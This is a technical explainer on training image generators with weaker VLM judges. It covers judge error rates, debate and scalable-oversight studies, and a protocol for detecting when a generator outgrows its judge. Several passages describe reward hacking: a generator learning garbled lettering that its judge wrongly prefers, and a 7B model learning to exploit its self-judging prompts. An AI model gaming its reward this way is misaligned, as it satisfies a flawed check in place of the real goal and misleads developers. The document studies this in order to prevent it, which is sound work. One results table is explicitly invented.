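The reference images came from Qwen-Image, a newer generator, so part of the improvement may come from imitating a better model. A developer whose generator is already among the best would need another source of references, such as photographs or artists' work.

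## Using a weaker judge to train a more capable generator

As image generators improve, developers may run out of judges that are clearly better than the model they are training. A weaker judge can still help, depending on how it is weaker. It may have fewer parameters than the generator, which matters little in itself. In the Arena recipe, for example, a 27B reward model helped improve the 32B FLUX.2-dev. The judge may also be worse at the task, as when a model that often fails at integration grades another model's integrals. Or it may be unable to detect the remaining differences between the generator's outputs. Only this last weakness rules out progress, because the scores then contain no information about which output is better.

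Most judges of images can't generate them at all, but this hardly limits their use in training a generator. Bhatnagar tested the version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that Flow-GRPO had trained with rewards from an object detector, using prompts that specify one object's position relative to another. People marked 92.4% of its images as correct, compared with 26.6% for the original model. On prompts about everyday objects that the detector doesn't recognise, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 92.8%, according to two automatic judges. The generator evidently learned something more general than the detector could check, although these prompts followed the same sentence templates as the training prompts.

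### Why a weaker judge can help

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Finding the integral of x·eˣ takes some technique, but anyone who can differentiate can check the answer (x − 1)·eˣ, because its derivative is eˣ + (x − 1)·eˣ, or x·eˣ. Similarly, counting five cats in a picture is easier than drawing them. This advantage varies with the task. GPT-4o, for example, did little better than chance at telling possible body poses from impossible ones.

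Random errors also average out. The earlier figure of 90% for the majority of nine independent verdicts, each with a 70% chance of being right, is the probability that at least five of them are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9, = 0.90

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k verdicts are right.

Training on many pairs averages over a judge's errors, even without repeated votes on each pair. If a judge is right with probability p and its errors are random, its wrong verdicts cancel some of the right ones and leave 2p − 1 of a perfect judge's signal, or 0.4 at 70% accuracy. The number of comparisons needed grows roughly as 1/(2p − 1)², so a judge with 70% accuracy needs about six times as many as a perfect one. At 59%, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on same-model pairs, a judge needs about 31 times as many. Random errors alone therefore slow training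 but don't make it harmful.

### Errors that do not average out

Now suppose the judge always picks the wrong image in 20% of pairs, because it overlooks some flaw, and is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Its accuracy is still 70%, but taking the majority of nine verdicts raises it only to 80%, and more votes can't raise it further.

Training can also make such pairs more common. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of ordinary pairs but always prefers an image with garbled lettering to one without it. If 2% of pairs contain this difference, the judge's accuracy is 88%. Once the generator has learned to add garbled lettering and 40% of pairs contain the difference, accuracy falls to 54%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

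Different VLMs share many of these errors. The table shows how often other VLMs accepted picks from Bhatnagar's best-of-16 test that people marked as wrong. For comparison, the last column gives the same rate for wrong images from the model trained on the detector.

| Judge | Wrong images that a VLM picked | Wrong images from the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.7% | 18.8% |
| Idefics3-8B | 32.2% | 17.7% |
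| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.1% | 14.6% |

Idefics3 uses a language model from a different family, and Qwen3-VL-32B is four times the size of the 8B judge, but neither difference helped much. The two columns come from different versions of the generator, so selection may not explain the whole gap. The gap was larger in a second check on new images.

### Evidence from text models

The best-known positive result comes from a text-only experiment. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to judge a 7B Qwen model's integrals without showing it the correct answers. On the qualifying exam for MIT's Integration Bee, GPT-4o scored 42% and the Qwen model scored 50%. After training on GPT-4o's judgments, the Qwen model averaged 67%. The exam has only 20 problems, so the gain amounts to three or four problems. GPT-4o was also weaker than the Qwen model only at integration,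 and Simonds and colleagues found it harder to fool than a small judge.

In another experiment, a 7B model judged its own answers to an arithmetic puzzle. During training, it learned to exploit three of the four judging prompts tested, all but the most explicit one. A judge can therefore be unreliable even when answers are easy to check.

A weak model can also help without giving a verdict. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a 3.8B model criticise a 14B model's answers, which the larger model then revised. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the share of tasks with at least one success in 16 attempts rose from 77.8% to 90.8%. But it still reached 88.0% when the researchers reused critiques that had turned right answers into wrong ones, so most of the gain probably came from having a second try. The critiques mattered more on GPQA Diamond, a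 set of graduate-level science questions, where the share rose from 83.8% to 90.4% with ordinary critiques but was 83.3% with the harmful ones.

Jin and colleagues then trained the larger model to answer as it would after reading a critique, but without seeing one. Its average IFEval score rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. In a similar experiment with smaller models, accuracy on science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but finished at 39.3%. The researchers kept only critiques that led to a correct revision, so they needed a source of supervision besides the weak critic to recognise correct answers.

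### Tests that vary the judge of an image generator

Few experiments keep the image generator fixed and vary the judge. The most detailed is *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which trained FLUX.1-dev and a version of Seedream 3.0 with judges of five sizes. The judge is asked whether each new image is better than a reference image, and the reward is its probability of answering "yes". The last two columns show how well the trained generators followed 240 prompts, as judged by people.

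| Judge | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on unfamiliar data | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1B | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2B | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4B | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8B | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26B | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

The 1B judge improved FLUX more than half as much as the 26B judge did, but it hardly helped Seedream, the stronger generator. The generator's size may matter too, since replacing the 8B judge with the 26B one added 3.2 points for Seedream but only 1.8 for a version with about a fifth of its parameters. Better generators thus seem to need better judges, although two generator families are weak evidence for a general rule.

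Wu and colleagues conclude that a judge's accuracy on unfamiliar data predicts training results better than its accuracy on familiar data, but their figures are mixed. Across the five judges, accuracy on unfamiliar data correlates more strongly with Seedream's results (0.89 against 0.82) but less strongly with FLUX's (0.75 against 0.88).

A weak judge can also make a generator worse. In *ReasonGen-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) first taught the 7B generator Janus-Pro to write a plan before drawing, then trained it on yes-or-no verdicts from Qwen2.5-VL. With the 7B judge, the generator's GenEval score rose from 0.57 to 0.86. With the 3B judge, the score fell to 0.45, and the generator's success at drawing a single requested object fell from 0.86 to 0.50. Janus-Pro had scored 0.80 before it learned to plan, so part of the gain with the 7B judge was recovered performance. The training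 had no KL penalty, which may have made the small judge easier to exploit.

A 1B judge helped in one experiment, while a 3B judge did harm in another. Wu and colleagues had trained the 1B judge on preference data and used its probabilities, whereas the 3B judge was an ordinary VLM that gave only yes or no. As with SpectraReward, the form of the score can matter more than the judge's size. Liu and colleagues compared images from the generator Z-Image before and after training, with Gemini as the grader. When the reward was prompt likelihood, the trained model's wins exceeded its losses by 26.8 points with a 32B judge and 18.3 with an 8B judge. When the same 32B judge wrote ratings instead, the trained model lost slightly more often than it won.

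These experiments show that small judges can improve large generators. They don't establish how far a generator can improve beyond what its judge can detect, because they vary the judge's size rather than its ability to detect a particular flaw.

### Weak labels and debate in other visual tasks

Most research on weak supervision of stronger vision models concerns recognition. *Vision Superalignment* (2024) and *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) both study how a strong model learns classification from a weaker model's labels.

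Cao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning*, study a case closer to judging. They used five existing quality scorers to label 200,000 videos and trained a separate 7B VLM on each scorer's labels. The students matched their teachers on familiar kinds of video and outperformed them on unfamiliar kinds, such as game footage. For example, FAST-VQA's student had a rank correlation of 0.550 with human ratings, compared with 0.486 for FAST-VQA itself. A student with broader visual knowledge can apparently learn a teacher's general standard without copying all its mistakes. Because these students are also judges, the result is evidence that a weak judge can train a better judge, but it doesn't show that a weak judge can train a better generator.

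Debate gives a weak judge arguments to check. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had pairs of 7B VLMs debate image questions that they answered differently. The judge saw only their arguments and image descriptions. On these questions, the strongest VLM was right 55.0% of the time on its own, and the judge was right in 60.5% of the debates involving that VLM. With consultancy, in which one VLM defends its answer before the judge, the judge was right 59.9% of the time. Debate's advantage was larger for the weakest VLM, at 59.3% against 46.5%.

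Fine-tuning LLaVA-OneVision on the judge's reasoning raised its average score on three benchmarks from 63.2 to 67.5. But the judge was weaker only in that it couldn't see the image. It had 32 billion parameters, so some of the gain may come from copying a larger model's reasoning. Debate also can't reveal a flaw that both debaters miss.

Debate is less clearly useful when the judge can see everything the debaters can. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compares debate with letting the judge answer directly and reports mixed results on tasks that include multimodal reasoning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on code and logic. Adding a critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the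 judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. One critique worked about as well as a full debate, so the method takes little enough compute to try on images.

### Strengthening a weak judge

Asking separate questions about each part of a prompt can help as much as using a larger judge. In Bhatnagar's best-of-16 test, an 8B VLM that answered one question about the whole prompt picked a correct image for 60.8% of prompts, according to an object detector. The 14B and 38B models from the same family reached about 64% and 62%. A different 8B VLM reached 64.0% by answering separate questions about objects, counts, colours and positions, though the change of model may explain part of that gain.

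A reference image gives the judge something to compare with. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, adding references raised FLUX's score from 71.6 to 73.0 and Seedream's from 81.0 to 81.6. The quality of the references mattered more than their presence. Seedream scored 83.6 when the references were the best two of 16 images and 80.6 when they were the worst two. The references came from the generator before training, so a developer should replace them once the generator's new images nearly always beat them.

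Tools can supply information that the judge would otherwise miss. For prompts that asked for specific wording, Bhatnagar used text-recognition software to compare the text in each image with that wording. Picking the best of about six images this way matched a single image from a model trained on lettering, when judged by a VLM. Software can also create training pairs with known answers. Cao and colleagues compressed the same video by different amounts, so they already knew which copy was better. Creating pairs this way works only for flaws that a program can add.

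A small set of human labels is most useful for finding what the judge misses. Bhatnagar used 320 labels to choose a stricter threshold for accepting an image, but the judge still accepted 40.0% of another VLM's wrong picks, down from 40.9%. A new threshold won't fix mistakes the judge makes with high confidence. A developer can instead sort the mistakes by type, then write a question, add a tool or collect more training pairs for each common type.

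### Testing whether a generator has outgrown its judge

A generator has outgrown its judge when people can still tell its better images from its worse ones but the judge can't. To test for this, a developer can take the newest checkpoint every few hundred steps and generate two images for each of about 400 new prompts. Three people choose the better image in each pair, and the judge scores both exactly as it does in training. A fourth person rates the pairs too, to show how well one careful rater can match the majority. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

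| Training step | Judge agrees with majority | Fourth person agrees with majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 86% |
| 300 | 62% | 85% |
| 600 | 53% | 84% |

With 400 pairs, the margin of error is about five points, so by step 600 the judge may be no better than chance. People still agree about which images are better, so the generator has room to improve, but this judge can't guide it. The developer should go back to an earlier checkpoint and strengthen or replace the judge before continuing. If the fourth person's agreement had also fallen to about 53%, the images would probably be too similar in quality for any judge to provide much signal. If accuracy is clearly below 50%, like HPSv3's 41.2% on newer posters, the judge tends to score the worse images higher, and training should stop at once.

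Human comparisons of random image pairs can miss an exploit that is still rare. GRPO gives the most extreme advantages to the highest- and lowest-scoring images in each group, so the developer should also have people compare those two images for each prompt. If people often prefer the lowest-scoring image, the judge is already pushing training in the wrong direction, even if its accuracy on random pairs still looks acceptable.
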